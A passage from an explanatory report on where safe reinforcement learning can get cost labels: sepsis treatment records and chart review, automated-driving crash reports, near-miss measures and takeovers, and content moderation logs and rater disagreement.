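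Even the limit of 1 depends on how the dose is recorded. Auchet and colleagues express doses as norepinephrine bitartrate, a salt that is about half norepinephrine by weight. In a hospital that records the weight of the norepinephrine alone, the same limit would be about 0.5.

The policy that Fang and colleagues trained with their dose limits recommended almost no vasopressors. Its highest recommended dose was 0.0011 µg/kg/min, roughly a thousandth of the limit. The limit alone can't explain this, because a dose of 0.9 would also have incurred no cost. One possible reason is that the learning method imitates recorded stays that combine high reward with low cost, and many of those patients were probably not ill enough to need the drug.

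### Learning the limit from clinicians' habits

Fang and colleagues concluded that a fixed limit ignores how much patients differ, and proposed inferring the cost from what clinicians do. Their method, the Constraint Transformer, is a form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which assumes that experts already respect the right limits and tries to work out what those limits are. It has three steps:

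1. A model learns from the records to predict the doctors' next action and the patient's next state.
2. The researchers ask this model for a higher total reward than the doctors achieved. It generates ten-step treatment sequences, which the paper calls "violating data".
3. A second network learns a cost function C that is low for recorded sequences and high for generated ones. Training increases this difference:

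average of log C(generated) − average of log C(recorded)

The network uses the patient's history at each step because doctors do. The cost of a sequence is a weighted sum of its step costs. The researchers then train a constrained policy on these costs.

The second step makes the bold assumption that a treatment with a higher reward than the doctors' is a violation. A higher reward here means less organ failure, so if the model found a treatment that really was better, that treatment would also count as a violation, because the method cannot distinguish the two.

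Fang and colleagues assume that clinicians behave optimally, and they acknowledge as a limitation that this may not hold. Their explanation of a check on the cost function also conflicts with the assumption. In stays held out for validation, patients with higher inferred costs died more often, which they attribute largely to poor medical decisions. Clinicians from the same hospital made those decisions, and training had treated such decisions as optimal. Severity of illness seems at least as good an explanation, because the inferred cost also rose with SOFA and with lactate, a blood marker of how sick a patient is.

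The resulting policy never recommended more than 0.11 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, whereas the doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so even the sickest patients would receive a dose near the bottom of that range. The paper nevertheless says the policy is not overly conservative.

The main test of quality has the same problem as the 90% figure. It takes equal numbers of patients who survived and died, picks the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and reports how many of those survived. Choosing patients at random would give about 50%. The policy with the inferred cost scored 60.0%, and the same learning method with no cost scored 58.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A policy that gives hardly any vasopressor will match doctors' doses most closely for patients who hardly needed it, and those patients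 tend to survive anyway. The policy also ranks first among ten on one standard estimate of how patients would fare under it and last on another.

Defining safety by clinicians' habits therefore works only if the clinicians were mostly right, the record contains their reasons, and unusual treatment is usually dangerous. OGSRL's guardian relies on fewer assumptions because it only checks that a treatment is common enough among similar patients, while the thresholds determine what counts as harm. This use of habit seems more defensible, because common treatments at least come with data about their results. But the guardian would also allow too much fluid if doctors routinely gave it. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, so it also includes habits that doctors have since abandoned.

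### Asking reviewers to find the harm

Record review addresses harm more directly, because a clinician reads the chart and judges whether care hurt the patient. The standard two-stage procedure comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined American hospital records from 1984. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) applied a version of this procedure to 350 orthopedic admissions at a Swedish hospital.

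A nurse first checked every record for 18 criteria that can signal an adverse event, which is unintended harm caused by health care rather than by the disease. The criteria include an unplanned return to the operating room, a hospital-acquired infection and a transfer to intensive care. The nurse judged whether each criterion found pointed to a possible adverse event, and sent the 111 records with possible events to physicians. For each possible event, a physician rated on a six-point scale how likely it was that care had caused the harm. Events scoring 4 or more, meaning a likelihood above 50%, counted as adverse events. The physician then rated preventability on a similar scale with the same cutoff. Either rating could serve as a cost label, but the preventability rating excludes harm that better care would not have avoided.

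A second team reviewed the same records with the Global Trigger Tool, which has a longer list of mostly narrow triggers. Its nurse read only the relevant parts of each record and spent at most 20 minutes on it. After the physicians' review, the first team had found 151 adverse events and the second 99. The teams then checked each other's findings and produced a combined list of 160. Against that list, the first team's sensitivity was 94% and the second team's was 62%. Most of the difference came from less severe events, such as urinary retention and rashes. The second team also knew less about orthopedics.

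Reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down. Gutierrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, examined 3,354 discharges from three hospitals and found at least one adverse event in 36.6% of them. They recorded no adverse event when the notes did not explicitly mention harm, even if a trigger and the patient's outcome strongly suggested it. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it makes hospitals with poorer notes appear to do less harm.

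### Why preventability is the hardest judgment

Several studies have measured how well reviewers agree. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a committee at a Dutch hospital judge 50 records of deceased patients again without seeing its earlier verdicts. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths at a Canadian hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). Woo, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, compared pharmacists' and physicians' verdicts on harm from medicines. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) collected results from 23 earlier studies.

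| Study | Judgment | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Was there an adverse event? | 50 records, judged twice | Kappa 0.64 |
| Klein and colleagues | Was it preventable? | 23 events | Kappa 0.32 |
| Manaseki-Holland and colleagues | Was the adverse event preventable? | Range across studies | Kappa 0.21–0.76 |
| Manaseki-Holland and colleagues | Was the death preventable? | Range across studies | Kappa 0.10–0.50 |
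| Kobewka and colleagues | How preventable was the death? | 480 deaths | Intraclass correlation 0.14 |
| Woo and colleagues | Was the drug event preventable? | 1,356 events | Kappa 0.53–0.55 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Here it was 0.14, so most of the variation came from the reviewers. This is partly because 80% of the ratings were 0, which left little difference between cases. But individual reviewers also seem to miss most of the possibly preventable deaths. A statistical model of the ratings put 8.4% of the deaths in that category and estimated that a single reviewer would detect only a quarter of them.

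Disagreement this large can decide whether a hospital meets a budget. In the Dutch study, the committee found a preventable event in 17 of the 50 records the first time and in 11 the second time. If these events are the cost, the same care has a harm rate of 34% on the first review and 22% on the second, so it would exceed a budget of 25% the first time and meet it the second. With so few records, the drop could be due to chance. Who presents the case may also matter. One specialist studied each chart and presented it to the committee. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented a case both times and 0.03 when the presenter changed, though both estimates are very imprecise.

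A reviewer identifies an adverse event by finding an injury and a link to care, and charts often document both, as when a rash follows a new drug. To call the event preventable, the reviewer must also judge what a competent clinician would have done with the information available at the time, and whether that would have changed the result. Reviewers can't tell from the chart what would have happened under different care, and knowing how the case ended may sway their judgment. A cost label on a decision is supposed to record whether a different decision would have avoided the harm, so a preventability label is more useful than an adverse event label but less reliable.

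Klein and colleagues suspect the problem is that preventability lacks a clear definition. The drug study gives reason to doubt that a better definition would be enough. Its reviewers applied three methods, one based on best practice, one on errors and one on a fixed list of questions, and agreed with each other about equally well under each. After the reviewers settled their differences, the three methods gave nearly identical results, with pairwise kappas of 0.88 to 0.99. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how each reviewer read the case. For example, reviewers differed over whether responsibility lay with a patient who skipped doses, the doctor who prescribed the drug or a health system that failed to pass on information. This disagreement matters a great deal if the label is meant to apply to the doctor's decision.

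Good agreement seems possible in a narrow setting. In the Swedish orthopedic study, physicians on the same team agreed on preventability in 100% and 95% of the events they both reviewed. They had a written manual with detailed examples and had practiced on the same records, and many of the events were familiar complications of surgery. But each team double-checked only 30 to 43 events, and the figures don't show whether physicians at another hospital would have agreed.

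### How many reviews would be enough?

Averaging several independent reviews reduces the error. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k reviews has:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate that at a kappa of 0.35, a case needs 8 to 17 reviews to support a high-stakes decision. Using 0.35 for ρ in the formula, 8 reviews give a reliability of 0.81 and 17 give 0.90. At 0.14, the figure from the Canadian deaths, 25 reviews are needed for a reliability of 0.8, and four give only 0.39. Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68 for four reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with their figure for one reviewer.

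In the Swedish study, physicians using the Harvard method took a median of six minutes per review. At that speed, reviewing each of the 18,923 sepsis stays used by OGSRL eight times would take about 15,000 hours. If nurses first screened out two-thirds of the stays, physicians would still need about 5,000 hours. Intensive-care charts surely take longer to read than the study's orthopedic charts, so both totals are probably low.

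A language model could read the charts much faster, but someone would still have to measure how many events it misses and how many it reports wrongly, and the result depends on the reference list. Suppose a model found exactly the 160 events on the combined Swedish list. It would have 9 false positives when scored against the first team's findings and 61 when scored against the second team's, even though every event it found was real. A fair test would need several independent reviews of each chart and a second look at any event that only the model flagged.

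Automating the preventability verdict is riskier. The drug study used a fixed list of questions, and certain answers settled the verdict automatically. With these questions, 45% of the events were rated "definitely preventable", compared with 6% when reviewers applied the best-practice definition. One frequent reason for the difference was a toxic drug level or an abnormal laboratory result. Some patients on the blood thinner warfarin, for instance, arrived with a clotting test outside the target range. Under the fixed questions, this counted as definitely preventable, but the reviewers thought an unpredictable passing illness might have caused it.

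## What can driving records supply as cost labels?

Driving logs measure movement far more precisely than hospital records measure health, but almost none of them contain an injury. The few recorded crashes can serve as costs, though most labels have to come from near misses, which are much more common.

### Reported crashes

In the United States, companies that make or operate automated vehicles must report many of their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The agency first ordered this in 2021, and the current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025 (NHTSA). A company must report any crash that caused an injury or certain property damage if its automated driving system was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA). The duty therefore still applies if a human took over just before impact (Truck Driver News, *automated vehicles face new crash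 reporting review*). Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones by the 15th of the following month. Reporting duties are narrower for driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human.

A 2026 NHTSA notice lists changes from earlier versions of the order. Less severe crashes of automated vehicles now have to meet a property damage threshold to be reportable, and a second company no longer has to report the same crash unless it has different information. If reports are counted as costs across versions, the measured harm rate could fall without any change in the driving.

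The bigger problem is that crashes are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, or one for every 79 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show that its driving policy is no deadlier than that. If a policy causes r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is about e^(−rm). At the national rate, this chance falls to 5% only after about 240 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need to drive for about 48 years without a death.

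Minor crashes are more common, but still too rare to label individual steps. *HERMES* (Islam and Das, 2026) gives US totals for 2024 of 39,254 deaths and 6.18 million police-reported crashes, or 157 crashes per death. At the 2023 death rate, that is roughly one crash per half a million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour and ten recorded steps per second, a log would contain one crash in about 600 million steps, so nearly every policy would appear to meet its budget.

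Police reports also miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes, according to Li and colleagues. If companies comply with the federal order, their records will be more complete than police reports, and an automated fleet could look worse than human drivers partly because more of its crashes are reported.

The details in a crash report can be unreliable too. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, asked four crash experts to read 50 police narratives from Iowa and decide whether each crash was related to an intersection. Their answers matched the report's coded field in only 49% to 67% of cases. Iowa's narratives average 38 words, so some probably don't contain the answer. If a field this simple is in doubt, it would be unwise to use such reports to judge whether a lane change was reckless. Crashes also count as bad outcomes regardless of who caused them, so a robotaxi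 rear-ended at a red light gets the same cost as one that runs the light and crashes.

### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Traffic engineers have long tried to get around the shortage of crashes with surrogate safety measures, which use the movements of road users to estimate how close they came to colliding. The best known is time to collision (TTC), the time left before impact if both road users keep their current speed and direction:

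TTC = gap / closing speed

If a car is 20 m behind a stopped van and approaches it at 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 20 / 10 = 2 s. With a threshold of 1.5 s, this step would have a cost of 0.

When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time (PET) is the interval between one leaving a point and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 12.0 s and the car reaches the same spot at 13.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Islam and Das point out that PET is poorly suited to warnings because it is known only once the first road user has cleared the spot. This delay doesn't matter when labeling a log afterwards. But PET can make a near-crash look harmless if the car brakes hard, stops just short of the pedestrian and waits, because the car may then reach the spot five seconds later.

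TTC has the opposite problem with braking because it assumes that nobody will brake. Suppose the car behind the van slows at a steady 3 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 m to stop, so it comes to rest with 3.3 m to spare. During the maneuver, however, the TTC falls below its initial 2 s. For a car that brakes at a constant rate a and stops a distance s behind a stationary vehicle, the lowest value is:

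lowest TTC = √(2s / a)

The minimum time to collision here is √(2 × 3.3 / 3), just under 1.5 s, so a normal stop gets a cost of 1. Even gentle braking at 2 m/s² produces a minimum of 1.4 s if the driver stops 2 m behind the van. This is one reason so many events under 1.5 s end safely. An analyst could ignore low speeds, but would then have to justify a second threshold.

TTC can also miss danger. If one car follows another at a distance of 5 m and both travel at 30 m/s, their closing speed is zero, so their TTC is infinite until the lead car brakes.

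Small tracking errors can also distort these measures. If software calculates speed from positions recorded 0.1 s apart, an error of 10 cm in one position changes the closing speed by 1 m/s. The 2 s in the example could then be calculated as anything from 1.8 to 2.2 s. Islam and Das cite a 2026 comparison in which automatically measured PET was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values from accurate trajectories.

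### Do surrogate measures predict crashes?

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li and colleagues argue that safety research should learn much more from near misses. Yet they conclude that TTC values between 1.0 and 2.5 s have no agreed meaning, and that the correlation between surrogate counts and crash counts changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design. They consider surrogate measures reliable for ranking events by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. A surrogate might therefore correctly show that one policy is safer than another without showing whether either is safe enough, which is a serious limitation for cost labels because a budget is an absolute limit.

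High scores in this field often measure something other than crash prediction. The HERMES model, which represents an intersection as a network of interacting vehicles and pedestrians, detected 95.7% of conflict sequences at a false alarm rate of 5%. At a second, similar intersection, it detected 91.5% without retraining. But a conflict is a near miss, so the link from conflicts to crashes still needs separate evidence.

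Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events rarer than any in the data, tries to supply that link. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied it to Waymo data from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They took the most dangerous moment for each pair of vehicles in a 20-second block and fitted a curve to these extremes. If a TTC of zero counts as a crash, extending the curve to zero gives the chance of one. With x standing for TTC, the standard formula is:

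chance of a value below x = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(μ − x)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is a typical lowest TTC, σ measures the spread, and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. Anis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models of this type predicted crashes better than traditional statistical methods. Their own best model fitted the near-miss data 6% to 11% better than the alternatives on a standard criterion, but this criterion doesn't measure how well the model predicts crashes.

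Li and colleagues object that the method depends on assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let μ be 3 s and σ be 0.3 s:

| Tail shape ξ | 1% of blocks have a TTC below | Implied chance of a crash per block |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.9 s | 0 |
| −0.05 | 1.8 s | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 1.6 s | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 s | 1 in 3,300 |

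The four curves differ by at most half a second at an observable level, but one implies that crashes are impossible and another that they are fairly common. With enough blocks, an analyst can narrow down ξ, provided the same curve holds for the last second before impact. It may well not, because drivers brake and swerve in that second.

### Takeovers by a human driver

When a safety driver takes control of an automated car, the log records a human judgment at an exact time, which can serve as a cost label. But the driver may have acted out of danger, caution or convenience, and the log can't show which takeovers prevented a crash because it doesn't record what would have happened without them (the selective labels problem). The labels also depend on the driver, since the same car would get more cost labels with a nervous driver than with a relaxed one.

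*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeover logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Giving every takeover a cost of 1 would treat a missed turn the same as a near-collision with a pedestrian.

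Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to remove the takeovers that don't reflect a failure of the driving policy. Their method looks for surprising behavior by other road users:

1. A model trained on the policy's past driving predicts where each nearby road user could be one second later, and generates 1,000 possible positions.
2. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, the method flags the road user's behavior as unfamiliar.
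3. The method searches back from the takeover to the first flagged moment and treats it as the start of the cause.
4. If it finds no such moment, it labels the takeover "casual" and discards it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which they assumed to be casual takeovers. It classified 92.5% of them as casual, and 99.7% when it considered only objects within 20 m. This shows that the method rarely finds a cause in uneventful traffic, but not how often it would recognize a real driver's unnecessary takeover, which might well happen in unusual traffic.

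In a second test, the researchers placed garbage on a simulated road to represent obstacles that the car's perception system had missed. The method classified 94.7% of 600 frames as having no cause in the driving policy. This was the intended answer because perception was at fault, but the car would still have hit the obstacle. A filter like this can help decide which part of the software to retrain, but using it to label harm would set the cost of some real dangers to zero. It could also assign zero cost when the car ran a red light while everyone else behaved normally.

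For the takeovers the method keeps, finding the cause seems to help. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of cyclists or pedestrians rushing across the road and 100 of vehicles cutting in, and trained on fewer than 5% of them. A policy trained on plain replays of the logs collided in 45% of the crossing tests and 42% of the cut-in tests. With DRARL, the rates were 0% and 6%. When the researchers chose the start of the cause at random, the policy collided in 12% of the crossing tests and 35% of the cut-in tests, and got stuck in another 39% of the crossing tests. Starting from the takeover itself brought almost no improvement, presumably because the mistake had already happened.

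Ren and colleagues keep the imperfect takeovers and try to correct what the car learns from them. Drivers often react late, so imitating the recorded path can teach the car to react late too. For each moment, they assemble alternative paths. Five move the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 s. Another 128 come from the car's own plans and random variations on them, in case the takeover was unnecessary or an earlier correction would send the car off the road. A scoring model learns to prefer paths close to good driving and to give lower scores to any recorded path that led to a takeover within six seconds. An alternative replaces the recorded path as the training target only within those six seconds and only if it scores clearly higher.

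The researchers compared the resulting models in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs. The original driving model completed 70.87% of them without a collision or other failure. Imitating the recorded driving raised this to 75.30%, and the new method raised it to 81.60%. In a separate comparison, the method replaced about 34% of the targets before takeovers. Replacing a target whenever any alternative scored higher raised that share to 78% but lowered the success rate by two percentage points.

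These results support the idea that takeover data needs correcting, though the other vehicles in the test followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car. The method also doesn't determine which takeovers were necessary. Training the scoring model penalizes the car's driving in the six seconds before a takeover equally, whether or not the takeover was justified. The alternative paths may reduce this effect, but an analyst who wants a cost label would still need someone to judge the danger.

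### What can people and models see in video?

A reviewer who watches the video can distinguish a calm stop from a narrow escape. Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AutoDrive*, trained vision-language models to do the same. They started with about 10,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds each, roughly 1,000 of collisions and 9,000 of near-collisions. They cut these into clips of four to six seconds, which gave about 43,000 clips of normal driving, 9,000 of near-collisions and 1,000 of collisions. Normal driving makes up a far larger share of driving on the road than of this dataset, because every clip came from a video of an incident, although the paper says the imbalance reflects real driving.

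Without special training, the model Cosmos-Reason1 recognized none of the collisions and classified 35% of test clips correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. A model trained on the original class balance also couldn't identify collisions. After the researchers repeated the rarer clips and added captions and questions about the scenes, Cosmos-Reason1 reached 77% accuracy and found 55% of collisions. Another model, NVILA, reached 86% accuracy and found 70% of collisions and 92% of near-collisions.

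The test set had 66 clips of each class, but incidents are much rarer in ordinary driving logs. NVILA mislabeled two of the 66 normal clips, or about 3%. At that rate, a log of 100,000 clips (about 140 hours of driving) with ten real incidents would produce around 3,000 false labels, or 300 for each real incident. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, since this estimate rests on only two errors. The model could still save time by choosing clips for a person to check, but its raw labels would greatly overstate the cost.

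People don't always agree about danger in video either. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare a path planned by software with an expert driver's path in the same scene. The annotators judged whether the planned path added any threat, including a possible future one, and could answer "not sure". Five people labeled 151 difficult scenes. Excluding scenes marked "not sure", the three who were researchers on the project gave matching answers in 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. The other two were less consistent.

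Training may explain most of the difference. At first, only one of the researchers knew the labeling rules in detail, and the other two labeled about as inconsistently as the outsiders. Their labels improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. Sun and colleagues didn't have time to train the outsiders in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether a company could get a kappa of 0.71 from hired labelers. Some disagreements were about the scene, such as whether a road was one-way. In others, a reviewer missed a small swerve toward traffic cones because they hadn't zoomed in.

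Even when people agree, their labels depend heavily on the question they are asked. The scenes came from a Waymo dataset that already had a human-based score for planned paths. Sun and colleagues found added threats in 40% of the paths in the highest-scoring group. In one scene, a path with a perfect score failed to yield to a cyclist, although the expert had yielded. Part of the gap may come from the new instructions, which tell annotators to flag every plausible future risk. Like any baseline, the comparison with an expert also misses shared mistakes, since a planner that copies an expert's mistake adds no threat.

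Sun and colleagues then trained models to predict the labels. Two small models were each right in 72% of all test cases. Without the cases on which annotators disagreed, accuracy rose to 93% for one model and 100% for the other. They conclude that much of the models' error came from ambiguous labels. That is plausible, but the published percentages are consistent with a filtered test set of only 14 cases, and real driving logs include ambiguous cases.

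### When does the danger begin?

Step labels also require a decision about when the danger starts. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "risk signal" as the earliest part of a video with enough visible cues for a person to infer that the risk has risen, before the incident begins. Its 1,648 videos cover car crashes, cruise ship collisions, arson and protests. In the 252 high-risk car videos, the signal lasted 1.38 seconds on average, compared with more than 40 seconds for ship collisions. At ten steps per second, a label could record visible danger on about 14 steps before a car crash.

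In a sample of videos labeled by both crowd workers and experts, the two groups always agreed on whether there was a risk, and their start and end times differed by fewer than four frames on average. This suggests that the start of visible danger is a usable label, at least in videos chosen because they clearly show an incident or clearly show none.

Models did much worse than people at predicting risk from these short clips. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.69, compared with 0.98 for humans. But the models received only one frame per second, so they may have seen just one or two frames of a typical car-crash signal. In the dashcam study by Bhat and colleagues, raising the rate from 1 to 30 frames per second increased accuracy from 41% to 76%. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the low frame rate.

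### Labeling actions that nobody took

All of these labels describe what a car did or what a planner proposed. A learner evaluating a lane change where the recorded driver stayed in lane also needs a cost for that lane change. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain such labels from crash reports. They converted written reports and ordinary driving logs into a common description of the road, the car and the obstacles. Given a new scene and a possible action, their system finds the most similar past cases and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which labels the action "unsafe", "safe" or "reasonable". Here "safe" means safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose.

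The researchers compared its answers with human labels for 1,275 pairs of scenes and actions:

| Past cases shown to the model | Reasonable actions identified | Unsafe actions identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Normal driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Normal driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Crash reports made the model less cautious. Some of this change was welcome, because without any past cases the model had labeled 37% of reasonable actions unsafe. But with the reports, half of the unsafe actions would get a cost of 0. Patrikar and colleagues found that many of these errors occurred when the system retrieved reports that didn't closely resemble the scene, and the model seemed to treat the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety. A version that also proposed and checked alternative actions labeled 24% of unsafe actions reasonable, instead of 36%.

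The researchers used only part of the available crash reports because of their budget, and they expect a larger collection to reduce the problem. When the model finds no similar case, they suggest telling it to think through what could go wrong. The model would probably still need that instruction even with every available report, because most dangerous maneuvers don't end in a crash.

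## What label should a moderated post get when people disagree?

Driving logs contain few judgments about danger. Moderation logs contain hundreds of millions of judgments, but these concern whether a post broke a rule, and people who read the same post often disagree about it. Take an invented post, a joke built on a coded insult for an ethnic minority. Three users report it. A classifier, which is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, gives it a score of 0.62. A moderator removes it, the author appeals, and a second reviewer restores it. An analyst could turn any of these entries into a cost label:

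| Entry in the log | Cost label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | 1 | Three people objected to the post, or to its author |
| Classifier score | 0.62 | A model estimated the chance of a violation |
| Removal | 1 | A moderator decided that the post broke a rule |
| Successful appeal | 0 | A second reviewer decided that it didn't |

None of these entries shows whether the joke hurt anyone.

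### What the log records

Platforms mostly enforce their own rules, which cover much more than harm to people. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' terms and conditions. In those six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU, of which 46% were spam and 4% were hateful conduct, based on figures in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If every removal got a cost of 1, a policy would learn more about spam than about anything else. A post that hurts the person it is about without breaking any rule would get a cost of 0.

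Many removals involve no human judgment. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Labels from these removals copy the classifier's decisions, including its mistakes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that platforms publish about their automated systems. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the posts its systems flagged broke its rules, and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.52, meaning that they flagged 52% of the posts that broke its rules. A system with these figures flags only 54 posts for every 100 that break a rule, so a harm rate based on its flags would be about half the true violation rate. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000, which is uninformative because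 nearly all posts are harmless.

People outside the companies can't easily check or redo the labels. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million records to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025, but the records contain only metadata and don't link directly to posts. The example record in the DSA Transparency Database's documentation has no field for the result of an appeal.

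Even the counts are unreliable. YouTube's own report lists about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million in the database. X reported 21 million such actions and submitted no records of them. Differences between platforms in the database therefore mostly reflect how they file records, not how much harm occurs on them. The dates can also mislead. On Pinterest, the median gap between when a post was created and when the platform made a decision about it was 372 days, so any harm probably happened long before the date of the record.

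### Appeals and reversals

A successful appeal looks like a correction to the log. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses the platforms' official files to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, with 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Maynard calls this the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate.

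It is a poor estimate of the error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much this matters:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints | Restored | Share of complaints | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
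| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Judged by successful complaints, Facebook's cybersecurity removals look eight times as bad as its hateful conduct removals. As a share of all removals, the two are the same. Few people complain about a cybersecurity removal, and nearly all who do are right, whereas a fifth of hateful conduct removals lead to a complaint and most of these fail. (The shares are approximate because some complaints concern removals from before January.)

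If every wrongly removed post led to a successful appeal, Facebook's error rate would be 3.3%. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 35%. Measuring the actual rate requires a random sample of all removals. Meta's *Precision* describes such a check, in which reviewers label a sample of removed posts again and a third person settles disagreements between two reviewers. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of Facebook's removals worldwide were correct by this measure at the end of the first half of 2026. The resulting error rate of about 9% is between the two estimates above, though it covers a different period and region.

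A reported error rate depends heavily on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in one quarter of 2025, but the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, most of which were never at risk of removal. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. In the next half-year, TikTok reversed its decision in almost half of the complaints it resolved. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the roughly 7 million reversals equal less than 3% of the 259 million actions TikTok says it took on its own initiative in that period.

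Reversals also correct the labels unevenly. Meta reports that it later restored 5.9% of the Slovenian Facebook posts it had removed by automated means, compared with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. Either the systems make more mistakes in Italian or Italian speakers complain more, and the published figures don't show which. If Italian speakers complain more, setting the cost of restored posts to 0 would correct many of the false labels in Italian but leave most of those in Slovenian. Meta cautions that some restored posts were not removed by mistake, and that some posts removed by mistake are never restored.

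People can also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints in the same six months and removed the post in 10% of cases. Outside reviewers side with the reporter far more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes brought to this independent body between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases about removed content and 63% of cases about content that stayed up. For reported hate speech that stayed up, the figure was 70%. These cases come from a small and determined minority of users and organizations, so they are even less representative of typical decisions than internal appeals are. The reviewers also apply the platforms' own rules, with reference to human rights, so a reversal still isn't a finding that the post hurt someone.

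Some reversals don't involve reading the post. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and decided for the user by default. Including these defaults, 88% of its decisions went against the platforms. Maynard finds a similar rate, 85.5%, across all such bodies in the second half of 2025 and wonders whether the cases that reach this stage are stronger. Defaults may explain much of the high rate. An analyst who treated every reversal as a corrected label would therefore, in many cases, be recording a platform's failure to send the content rather than a judgment about the post.

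### How much do raters disagree?

Researchers can avoid the log's problems by showing posts to raters and asking about harm directly, but the answers vary widely. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each person answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. The researchers excluded 19 people for careless work, like giving every conversation the same answer. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

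A trust and safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The harm rate in the same 350 conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher under the expert labels, a difference that would far exceed most safety budgets. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary chats, since these conversations came from deliberate provocation.

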